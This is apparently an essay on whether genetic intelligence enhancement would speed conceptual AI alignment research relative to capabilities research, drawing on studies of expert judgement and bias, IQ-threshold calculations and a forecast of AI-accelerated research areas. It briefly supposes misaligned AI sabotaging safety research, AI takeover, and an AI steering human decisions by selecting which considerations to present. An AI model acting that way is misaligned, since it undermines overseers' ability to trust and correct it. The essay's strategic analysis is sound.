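Conceptual alignment researchers have no experiments that would expose their mistakes, so they need to recognise for themselves when an idea is wrong. The case for enhancement depends on very intelligent people being able to judge ideas well with less feedback than AI systems need. If people develop good judgement only in fields where they get feedback on their mistakes, enhanced researchers would have much the same limitation as AI systems.

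### Alchemists and Einstein

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemy to argue for enhancing human judgement. They say that knowing how to turn lead into gold with nuclear physics should feel different from merely believing in a recipe, yet alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Scientists today also cling to pet theories until the evidence becomes overwhelming, and sometimes longer. Yudkowsky and Soares blame this on a lack of care and self-awareness, which they don't consider a fixed limit. They argue that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop trusting clever ideas that don't work. These people would still make mistakes, but would no longer be systematically overconfident.

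Suppose 2% of a researcher's ideas about a hard problem are right, and she believes 90% of her right ideas and 20% of her wrong ones. By the formula used earlier for AI answers that pass a check, only about 8% of the ideas she believes would be right. If enhancement doubled the share of her ideas that are right, that figure would rise to 16%. If it instead cut the share of her wrong ideas that she believes from 20% to 1%, the figure would rise to 65%. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly hoping for the second kind of improvement.

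The history of alchemy gives reason to doubt that intelligence alone enables people to judge their own ideas without feedback. Isaac Newton worked on alchemy for decades and wrote roughly a million words about it. Later chemists were about as intelligent but did better, because they weighed the inputs and products of their reactions and could build on a stock of reliable results. Supporters of enhancement can reply that even Newton was not intelligent enough. That is possible, but then nobody who has ever lived can show whether greater intelligence would be enough, except perhaps by coming close, as supporters say Einstein did.

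### How Einstein found general relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that Einstein worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, long before satellite clocks showed the discrepancies it predicts. He needed remarkably little evidence. He started in 1907 from the idea that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. This idea relied on a fact that physicists had already tested very precisely, that all bodies fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. He also knew that in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, which his own special theory of relativity ruled out.

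Other constraints narrowed the search. The new theory had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and speeds are low, and it had to conserve energy and momentum. Einstein also wanted its equations to take the same form in every coordinate system. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit rotates by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and the new theory had to account for this. Very few theories satisfy all these requirements, so careful thought could replace much of the experimentation that other research needs.

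Even so, Einstein took eight years and made serious mistakes. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a theory with incorrect equations, although his notebook shows that he had already considered and dropped something close to the right ones. He then devised an ingenious argument that equations of the kind he had originally wanted were unacceptable. His calculations with his friend Michele Besso showed that the 1913 theory gave only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, but he defended it for two more years. In autumn 1915 he noticed that its equations failed in a rotating frame of reference, where he had believed they held. He gave up the theory and within about two months had the correct equations, which gave 43.

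One of the most able physicists in history thus convinced himself of a false theory. A mathematical inconsistency and an old astronomical measurement helped him reject it. Both were forms of feedback, though far less than most scientists need.

Later tests also show how much Einstein depended on evidence. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by a little under 0.9 arcseconds. A German expedition planned to measure this during an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War prevented it. The measurement would probably have contradicted the theory he held at the time. His final theory doubled the prediction, and British astronomers measured a value close to the new one in 1919.

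We also remember Einstein because he turned out to be right. Gunnar Nordström developed a rival theory at about the same time that also fitted special relativity, and Einstein took it seriously. It implied that gravity does not bend light, so the eclipse measurements ruled it out. Einstein then spent much of his last thirty years looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, with few observations to guide him, and did not find one. This is weak evidence that his earlier success depended on the constraints as well as on his ability, since he was older by then and the problem may have been harder.

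### When experts can trust their intuition

Psychologists have studied this question in ordinary professions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they found that they mostly agreed. Experts develop reliable intuition only if their environment offers regular, informative cues and they have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them.

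Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Klein found that fire commanders usually considered a single option, imagined how it would play out and adopted it if they saw no problem. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock tracked political experts' forecasts over many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. A review by James Shanteau found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians but poor performance among stockbrokers and intelligence analysts.

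Kahneman and Klein also conclude that people have no inner signal that distinguishes a correct intuition from a mistaken one. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of his predictions. Reports from the training school showed that they were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, so people can become very confident from several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another. This is a serious problem for the idea that real knowledge should feel different from an alchemist's illusion, at least in people as they are now. An elaborate story about how a future AI system will behave could also be convincing because its parts fit together.

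Kahneman and Klein's article is about quick judgements, but a researcher can spend months on an argument. They also think talent matters. The chess champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own but could recognise once someone led them through the position. If conceptual research works like this, enhanced researchers might find ideas that their ordinary colleagues could then check. But chess players learn from the result of every game, and Kahneman and Klein treat good feedback as necessary even for talented people.

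People can correct some errors of judgement without feedback. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from the results of a personality test. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's own diagnoses, without using any information about which were right. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same reasoning every time. Some poor judgement therefore comes from inconsistency, which a more careful person could reduce alone. But the formula would still repeat any systematic error in the clinician's reasoning, and only outside evidence or criticism would reveal it.

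### Do training and reflection protect philosophers?

Philosophers train for years to judge arguments that no experiment can settle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some participants read that one programme would certainly save 200 people, while the other had a 1 in 4 chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Others read the same options described as deaths, so the first programme meant that 600 people would die.

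The wording should not matter, but it made a large difference. In the combined results for this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% did when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it kills one person, or by pushing a man into its path, which kills him. Of the participants who read the diversion case first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who read the pushing case first. Philosophers showed about the same order effects as other participants, and so did the philosophers who said they were experts on these problems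 or already had stable opinions about them.

Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long to answer, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller.

The order effect on trolley cases replicated a finding from *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), but another result from that study did not hold up. In 2012, the order of the cases seemed to influence whether philosophers later endorsed the general principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, with 62% agreeing in one order and 46% in the other. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%. There is therefore good evidence that philosophers' verdicts on particular cases are unstable, but it is less clear that their principles are too.

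David Mandel argues that choosing differently depending on the wording could be rational, because "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 people will die" that at least 600 will. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect the second scenario as much as the first, but participants' second answers shifted towards the option that their first scenario had favoured. They add that experts who knew the intended meaning should have shown smaller effects. They accept that some other rational explanation may exist.

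The median response in the study took under two minutes, even with encouragement to reflect, which is very different from writing a philosophy paper that colleagues criticise for months. The study shows that training does not make people's first reactions to a case reliable. Careful argument might still correct those reactions, but philosophers often use them as evidence in their arguments, so an error can survive careful argument too.

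Results on other topics are mixed. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that extraversion still influenced verdicts about free will among people who scored well on a test of knowledge about the debate. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, professional philosophers are better than psychology students at suppressing misleading associations of a word, but are no less prone to the bias that this skill should protect them from.

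### Does higher intelligence reduce bias?

Enhancement would change people's intelligence rather than their training, and the evidence links higher intelligence to avoiding some biases but not others. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many classic biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included framing effects like the one in the disease scenario, and the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with something because they have already spent money on it. In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able people were better at avoiding some other errors, including belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. This result favors enhancement, since spotting invalid arguments is a large part of conceptual research.

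According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, effects such as framing are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Someone who sees only a version worded in terms of deaths has no reason to suspect that the wording is influencing them. Researchers usually have the same difficulty because nobody shows them two versions of their question side by side.

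The most relevant bias for people judging their own ideas is myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that its size is only very weakly related to intelligence across many kinds of experiment. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and the imbalance was just as large among more intelligent people.

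Much of this research used university students, whose narrow range of ability shrinks correlations, as it does with scientists' IQ scores. If ability and resistance to a bias correlated at 0.3 in the whole population, and the students' scores were 70% as spread out, the correlation among the students would be about 0.21. A narrow range could therefore hide some of a real relationship, but probably not all of it. The students were also far below the level of ability that supporters of enhancement have in mind, so the studies can't rule out a benefit that begins only there, though they offer no sign of one.

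Very intelligent people also don't always use their ability. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave a wrong intuitive answer, compared with up to 90% at less selective universities. Ability probably helped, but about half of a very able group still skipped a check that takes a few seconds.

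The puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich found that this test predicts how well people avoid biases even after accounting for their intelligence. They suggest it measures a tendency to settle for the first answer that comes to mind, which intelligence tests miss. If so, selecting embryos for IQ alone would reduce this tendency less than it would raise IQ. But the test is short and has right answers, so researchers could give it to many people more easily than a test of wisdom.

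Doing well on a test of reflective thinking may not be enough to make someone a good judge of their own ideas. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but the philosophers in their own study were still as susceptible to framing as other academics.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have both worked on alignment for many years and know each other's arguments well. In 2023 Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Yudkowsky considers it close to certain that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The two claims are not identical, but if Yudkowsky put the probability of a takeover at 95%, at least one of their estimates would be more than 36 percentage points from the one their shared evidence best supports.

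In a public debate in late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions on which they disagreed, so that they could test their views. They eventually found one about whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported results at gold-medal level. Yudkowsky had considered this about twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should move an undecided observer from even odds to about 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. This is modest evidence about who better understood AI progress, and it is little evidence of whether people can recognise a good solution to alignment.

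Carlsmith notes that some people think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, while others consider it basically irrelevant. One side may be right, but able people arguing in good faith have not been able to show each other which one. They may have started from different assumptions about how minds or technologies develop, and more intelligence would not necessarily reconcile those assumptions. Enhanced researchers might settle such questions quickly, or they might produce more sophisticated versions of both positions and leave everyone else to choose between them.

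### What discernment could add

Supporters of enhancement can still argue that people can judge some ideas without new evidence. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a researcher in neuroscience and AI safety, distinguishes judging ideas by new external evidence from judging them by discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, consistent with itself and consistent with what people already know. Evolution uses only external evidence and needs an enormous number of trials. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data or a computer to check their proofs.

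Most science uses both evidence and discernment. Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because researchers need discernment to work out which evidence to collect and what it means. He adds that in every field some people have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

Byrnes also answers a sceptic who claims that fields without reliable outside tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He thinks this is partly true but much too strong. Mathematics also has some feedback, since a mathematician can often refute a false conjecture in minutes by trying a small example. Philosophers use counterexamples too, but someone who faces one can give up a different premise or deny that the example is a problem.

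Discernment may also differ from the quickness associated with high intelligence. Byrnes cites Alexander Grothendieck, who felt clumsy next to other mathematicians but rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics. If the two abilities are largely separate, raising IQ may improve discernment less than supporters of enhancement hope. However, Grothendieck was presumably quick by ordinary standards, so his case is better evidence about differences among top mathematicians than about whether discernment needs intelligence.

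Extra intelligence would most plausibly help by letting a researcher check an idea against more constraints, as Einstein did with Newton's theory, energy conservation and Mercury's orbit. Suppose again that 2% of a researcher's ideas are right, that each constraint exposes half of the remaining wrong ideas, and that right ideas always survive. Myside bias weakens this process because a researcher attached to an idea may explain away half of the failures. Each constraint then removes only a quarter of the remaining wrong ideas.

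| Constraints checked | Response to a failure | Wrong ideas that survive | Chance that a surviving idea is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always accepts it | 12.5% | 14% |
| 3 | Explains away half | 42% | 5% |
| 8 | Always accepts it | 0.4% | 84% |
| 8 | Explains away half | 10% | 17% |

In this example, a biased researcher who can handle eight constraints does only slightly better than an unbiased one who can handle three. Enhancement would have its full effect only if something also reduced the bias. The table also assumes that eight useful constraints exist. Einstein had several precise ones from physics, but there may be very few for a question about an AI system that nobody has built, in which case extra capacity would help less.

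Other people can reduce the bias, since critics are seldom attached to the same idea. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Alignment researchers can use such methods without waiting for enhancement, though they work less well on mistakes that the whole team shares.

AI systems could also check ideas against many constraints, so any human advantage more likely comes from needing much less feedback. No scientist has learned from millions of graded answers as AI systems do. Byrnes also pointed out in January 2025 that people can permanently discard a belief once they see it makes no sense, whereas the AI models then available could correct themselves only within a single session.

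In the discussion under his post, Byrnes gives another reason to want understanding and judgement in the same mind. If an AI system advises people who understand a problem far less well than it does, they may make the final decision, but the system largely determines what they decide by choosing which considerations and analogies to present. The finding that AI can out-persuade expert debaters makes this more worrying. An enhanced researcher who understood the problem directly would not depend on the AI's summary. But the governments and companies that had to act on the researcher's conclusions would depend on the researcher's summary, though they would at least be dealing with another human.

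## Would enhanced researchers speed up capabilities research just as much?

People who could judge ideas with little feedback would also be good at inventing new kinds of AI. Some of the best arguments that enhancement would favour capabilities research come from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment, and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advance human germline engineering (Doom Debates, *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*, 2025). In his *FAQ* on whether AI will come too soon for genetic methods to help, he counts strong enhancement among the best ways to reduce the risk from AI, but some of the objections he collected in *HIA and X-risk part 2* give him pause.

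### Exploratory and resource-heavy capabilities research

Benson-Tilsen places capabilities research on a rough scale from "Red" to "Blue". Red research takes ideas that already work fairly well and pushes them as far as they will go, with large training runs, high salaries and a lot of publicity. Blue research is exploratory, such as a few people trying to devise a way of learning that has little in common with today's language models. He thinks Red research is the most likely to set off an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability) at any given moment, while Blue research does more to bring powerful AI closer in the long run.

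He expects enhancement to help most in fields where progress depends on difficult ideas, and less in fields where it depends on money, routine work or official approval. Exploratory research should therefore gain more than resource-heavy research. Suppose enhanced researchers work out difficult ideas 3 times as fast as ordinary ones and do everything else at the same speed. If difficult ideas make up 20% of resource-heavy research, the speedup formula gives 1 / (0.8 + 0.067) ≈ 1.15. If they make up 80% of exploratory research, it gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.267) ≈ 2.1.

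If difficult ideas also make up 80% of conceptual alignment research, D is about 1.9 compared with resource-heavy research and 1 compared with exploratory research. D for enhancement therefore depends on which kind of capabilities research would produce the dangerous system.

Exploratory research seems the more likely route to dangerous AI in the cases where enhancement matters. Enhanced researchers can only help if dangerous AI takes long enough to arrive for them to start work. If it does, either scaling up existing methods has fallen short or governments have restricted it. Governments can find a large data centre by its chips, heat and electricity use, but they would struggle to find, or even define, exploratory work that people do on ordinary computers and in conversation. Because exploratory research is the more likely route in both cases, a D calculated against today's large AI companies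 would be too high. However, an exploratory idea may still need a large training run before it becomes dangerous, and governments could intervene at that point.

Resource-heavy capabilities research would gain in other ways. It already attracts people and investment despite years of public warnings, and AI companies could recruit enhanced people more effectively than most employers. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that these companies might hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them, and that governments might do the same if a rival country had an enhancement programme. That rush would speed up capabilities research years before any enhanced researcher started work, with no matching gain for alignment.

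### Why alignment might make less use of extra ability

One of Benson-Tilsen's objections is that alignment offers researchers fewer places to start. Capabilities researchers always have a system that partly works, and they can see what it fails to do. He thinks most of the important alignment problems will appear only in AI systems far more capable than today's, so current experiments reveal little about them. Enhancement would also speed up neighbouring fields, such as computer hardware, neuroscience and mathematics, which he thinks are more likely to help people build some kind of mind than a safe one.

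A shortage of starting points leads to duplicated work. If each researcher picks an open problem at random and there are 1,000 to choose from, increasing the number of researchers from 50 to 100 raises the number of problems being worked on from about 49 to 95. With 20 open problems, the number rises only from about 18 to 20. Real researchers coordinate better than this, and very able ones might find new problems to work on, so the example exaggerates the difference.

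Benson-Tilsen also argues that ideas combine more productively in capabilities research than in alignment research. If a field has 5 training methods, 4 model architectures and 6 datasets, researchers can try 120 combinations, and one new training method adds another 24. A new idea in alignment often shows that some kind of solution cannot work, which is progress but doesn't give other researchers as many new things to try.

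Finally, Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment research is harder to divide among many people. He compares it to P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that several broad types of argument can never settle it, and anyone who doesn't know these results will probably waste time on an approach that cannot succeed. He suggests that alignment researchers also have to understand most of the known constraints before they can choose a promising direction, though he isn't sure the comparison is exact.

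These last two objections apply more to adding researchers than to improving them. Suppose a problem requires ten insights, each depending on the one before and taking an ordinary researcher a year. Ten ordinary researchers would still need about ten years, but one researcher who thinks twice as fast would need five. A researcher who can keep all the constraints in mind can also combine them well, like the one in the earlier example who checked ideas against eight constraints instead of three.

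Benson-Tilsen also argues that alignment gains most from enhancement that produces more extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research also benefits from many people who are only somewhat more intelligent. A modest gain for a large part of the population could therefore favour capabilities research, while a very large gain for a small group could favour alignment. If his remaining objection is right, and alignment depends more on traits with little connection to IQ, the benefit would be smaller in either case.

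### The argument from an ability threshold

Benson-Tilsen gave his main reply to such objections in the comments on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, a September 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A commenter asked how he knew that enhancement was a robust solution, since more intelligent people might race to build general AI faster. Benson-Tilsen answered that people need considerably more ability to make useful progress on alignment than on capabilities. Enhancement would then increase the number of people who can do alignment research by a larger factor than the number who can do capabilities research.

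He gave two reasons for believing in this higher threshold. First, capabilities researchers can tell much more easily whether they are getting better, and capabilities research seems to speed up when it receives more resources, which he thinks is barely true of alignment so far. Second, he considers himself very intelligent but not intelligent enough to get properly started on alignment, and he has seen people more intelligent than himself fail too. He didn't expect others to give the second reason much weight.

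The personal evidence is weak because a threshold is only one explanation for these failures. Alignment might be too hard for any biologically possible human, as the commenter suggested, or it might require experiments that nobody can do yet. In either case, more intelligent people would fail too.

The normal distribution of IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, shows how much a threshold could matter. If enhancement raised everyone's IQ by 15 points, an IQ of 145 would go from 3 standard deviations above the mean to 2. The share of people above 145 would rise from 0.135% to 2.28%, about a 17-fold increase.

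| IQ threshold | People above it per million, before | People above it per million, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 22,750 | 158,655 | 7 times |
| 145 | 1,350 | 22,750 | 17 times |
| 160 | 32 | 1,350 | 43 times |

The increase grows with the threshold because the curve falls more steeply further from the mean. Suppose that useful capabilities research requires an IQ of 130 and useful conceptual alignment research requires 145. If each field's progress is proportional to the number of people above its threshold, and the fraction of them who choose that field stays the same, then D is about 17 / 7 ≈ 2.4. If the alignment threshold were 160, D would be about 6.

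### What the calculation assumes

The factors are large because the calculation treats everybody below a threshold as contributing nothing. If each 15 IQ points instead made any researcher 1.5 times as productive, the same enhancement would make both fields 1.5 times as fast, and D would be 1. Which model is right may depend on the task. A commenter on *Solve major open problems in physics/computer science/mathematics/other quantitative fields* thinks that mathematical research requires a minimum ability, but that many other tasks give more even returns to intelligence. The record of Olympiad contestants shows steady gains even among very able people, which is some evidence against a single sharp threshold in mathematics.

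Capabilities research may also have a high threshold. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses an economic study which found that, over ninety years, the average researcher became about 25 times less productive at making discoveries that lead to economic growth. One of several explanations offered at a conference on the study was that only the best researchers in a field make progress, and they already work in it. If the same is true of AI, capabilities research also depends on a few exceptional people, and its speedup would be closer to 17 or 43 times than to 7. If both fields have the same threshold, D is 1 however high that threshold is.

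The calculation also assumes that enhancement reaches everyone. If only 1% of people gained 15 points, the number above 130 would rise by 6% and the number above 145 by 16%, so D would be about 1.09. But if that 1% gained 45 points each, the number above 130 would rise by 36% and the number above 145 would be about 4.7 times as large, so D would be about 3.5. This supports Benson-Tilsen's view that a very large gain for some people would help alignment more than a small one.

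*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the bar for alignment much higher than an IQ of 145 or 160. It argues that people will probably have to solve philosophical problems that the present population could not solve within a few decades, so it calls for many people seven standard deviations above the mean. On a normal distribution, the expected number of people at that level in a population of 8 billion is about 0.01. Raising everybody by 15 points would increase it to about 8. If nobody alive can do the necessary work, enhancement would make alignment possible rather than faster, and the speedup would be undefined because there would be no existing progress to compare with.

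These figures assume that the normal curve holds far beyond anything psychologists have measured. Test makers usually calibrate an IQ test on a few thousand people at most. A sample of 2,000 should include about 45 people above 130 and three above 145, but probably nobody above 160. Test makers also convert raw results into scores that fit a normal curve, so the shape of the curve is partly a convention. The step from 145 to 160 may therefore not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 130 to 145. Some of the people with the very highest scores were also unusually lucky on the day of the test.

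Small errors in the assumptions greatly change the results at the top of the scale. If enhancement raised the mean by 15 points and widened the standard deviation from 15 to 16, the number of people above 160 would rise about 78 times instead of 43. If it narrowed the standard deviation to 14, the number would rise only about 21 times. Nobody knows which would happen, or whether any real method would raise everyone's score equally. The calculation is reasonable evidence that enhancement increases the number of people with rare high scores by a larger factor than the number with more common scores, but the factors for 160 and above are little more than guesses.

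### Steam engines and rockets

Another commenter in the discussion with Benson-Tilsen also guessed that alignment has a higher threshold, but thought this was only weak evidence that alignment is a harder problem for society. Isaac Newton, James Clerk Maxwell and Claude Shannon probably needed more ability for their work in physics and information theory than people needed to help invent decent steam engines or rockets. But the commenter thought steam engines and rockets were harder for society because they took more hours of work and probably more frustration and personal risk.

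Benson-Tilsen agreed, and guessed that alignment is both kinds of problem, needing fundamental ideas, as Maxwell's equations did, and a long engineering effort, as rockets did. This weakens the threshold argument for alignment as a whole. Suppose 40% of the work requires an IQ of 145 and the rest requires 130. Using the factors in the table, alignment research would become 1 / (0.4 / 17 + 0.6 / 7) ≈ 9 times as fast. If all capabilities research requires 130 and becomes 7 times as fast, D falls from 2.4 to about 1.3.

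D falls further if capabilities research also needs some fundamental ideas. If 40% of it requires an IQ of 145 as well, D returns to 1. Exploratory capabilities research may be like this, since its practitioners are looking for ideas that nobody has had. But they can usually test an idea once they have it, as researchers did with the Transformer, so they may need less foresight than alignment researchers.

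Some people doubt that alignment needs rare theoretical ability. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that essentially all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition instead of sophisticated theory, and that progress in aligning such systems will probably come the same way. If that is right, many moderately able people could do most of the work, so enhancement would not help alignment much more than capabilities by lifting more people over an ability threshold. AI assistance would probably also be more useful to alignment than the original argument assumes.

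### What would make D greater than 1?

A higher threshold increases alignment's speedup relative to capabilities, while a smaller benefit from adding people reduces it. A simple model combines these effects by assuming that N times as many capable researchers make a field N^λ times as fast. λ is 1 if people can divide the work perfectly, and lower if they often duplicate or wait for each other's work. With a λ of 0.5, four times as many researchers make a field only twice as fast.

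The table below again assumes that everyone gains 15 IQ points and that capabilities research requires an IQ of 130. The λ values in the last column are invented to represent Benson-Tilsen's concern that alignment is harder to divide.

| IQ that alignment research requires | D if λ is 1 in both fields | D if λ is 0.8 for capabilities and 0.5 for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 145 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
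| 160 | 6.1 | 1.4 |

With the less favourable values, D reaches 1 only if the threshold for alignment research is at least about 150, some 20 points above the one for capabilities research. The model probably understates the benefit for alignment, because it counts how many people pass the threshold and ignores how far above it they are. As the example of the ten insights showed, better researchers can help even where more researchers would not. Every value of D in the table is higher than the 0.38 in the earlier example of AI assistance, so the claim that enhancement is better for alignment than AI assistance is better supported than the claim that enhancement speeds up alignment more than capabilities research.

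The model leaves out where enhanced people choose to work. In the earlier example of 2,000 capabilities researchers and 100 alignment researchers, D was 1 when one in 21 enhanced researchers joined alignment. If adding people, relative to the size of the field, is only half as effective in alignment, about one in 11 would have to join to keep D at 1. A high threshold wouldn't help much if the people above it mostly went to work for AI companies.

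Benson-Tilsen hopes that young people will grow up seeing general AI as one of a few things that nobody should ever mess with. He also claimed that more able leaders of AI companies would see the danger better. A commenter in the same discussion doubted this, saying that the present leaders were already considerably more intelligent than the commenter but reasoned worse about the danger. Benson-Tilsen replied that people who reason well about it do so largely because they pay attention to others who are more intelligent and have thought about it longer, but he agreed that this was not a strong argument.

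Benson-Tilsen also accepts that enhancement could be bad overall even with a D above 1, if society needs a fixed amount of time to think about what it is doing.

Researchers could look for evidence of a threshold by comparing the early competition results or test scores of people who have made lasting contributions to exploratory capabilities research with those of people who have done so in conceptual alignment. If alignment requires rarer ability, its contributors should have scored noticeably higher. The comparison would be difficult because few people have made lasting conceptual contributions, and alignment researchers disagree about which contributions those are. Evidence about career choices would be easier to collect. Benson-Tilsen says that if very able young people turned out to be growing up much more enthusiastic about building general AI, he would be significantly less motivated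 to work on enhancement and would put much more effort into influencing the ideas they grow up with.

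## How large is the difference, and would enhanced researchers arrive in time to use it?

Most values of D in the earlier examples come from invented inputs, because nobody has measured how much either aid speeds up conceptual alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does give a rough forecast for AI assistance. It estimates the order in which AI will speed up ten areas of AI research to ten times today's pace.

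### A forecast that ranks research areas

Five of the areas count as safety research: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge), AI control (limiting the damage a misaligned system could do) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other five improve capabilities: pre-training algorithms (for the stage in which a model learns to predict text), post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and the efficiency of training and running models.

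The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to a speedup from AI, and took a weighted average. The last column below shows how much each factor adds to the gap between the two groups.

| Factor | Weight | Average score, safety | Average score, capabilities | Adds to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.01 |
| Engineering matters more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 0.38 |
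| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.18 |
| Little dependence on compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Low risk of sabotage by misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 0.30 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, a gap of 1.24. Capabilities research has better feedback, but its dependence on computing power almost cancels that advantage, so most of the gap comes from the smaller factors. Alignment theory, the area closest to conceptual alignment research, scores lowest at 4.04, and agent scaffolding scores highest at 7.35. Pre-training scores only 5.37, below three of the safety areas, because progress there depends heavily on computing power. The scores rank the areas but don't measure speedups, so dividing 4.04 by 6.45 would not give an estimate of D.

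All of this is one person's judgement after about a week of work. The forecaster skimmed papers and AI-written reports on each area, asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings, and averaged the human and AI ratings with weights of 5 to 3. The forecaster stresses how uncertain both the scores and the weights are. The analysis also leaves out how easily researchers can divide the work, and whether they would move between areas as AI took over some of their tasks.

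One commenter argued that capabilities research will lose part of its feedback advantage as AI improves. Capabilities researchers have to measure how capable a new system is, and once AI systems can do week-long tasks, a straightforward test also takes very long. Many alignment experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter made exceptions for efficiency work, which leaves a system's ability unchanged, and for pre-training, where researchers can already easily measure how well a model predicts text. If feedback in the other three capabilities areas became as poor as the safety average, the gap would halve to 0.62. The commenter also doubted that AI systems will necessarily sabotage safety research, but leaving out that factor only narrows the gap to 0.94.

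The ranking also depends on how much weight compute gets. Alignment theory scores a full 10 on that factor, while pre-training scores 2.12. Compute supplies almost three quarters of alignment theory's total, which would be 1.6 without it. If the weight rose from 2.5 to about 4, alignment theory would overtake pre-training. At about 5.4, the safety areas would match the capabilities areas on average.

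### When research waits for compute

A compute bottleneck is a limit on progress set by the computing power available for experiments. Someone who designs experiments twice as fast still has to wait for the chips to run them. Conceptual alignment research doesn't have this wait, because no experiment can settle its questions in time.

The speedup formula can count this wait as part of the work that an aid does not speed up. In the earlier example, AI made 80% of capabilities research and 30% of conceptual alignment research 10 times as fast, which gave speedups of 3.57 and 1.37 and a D of 0.38. If enhancement makes 90% of the work in both fields twice as fast, both speedups are 1 / (0.1 + 0.45) ≈ 1.82 and D is 1, 2.6 times the D of AI assistance.

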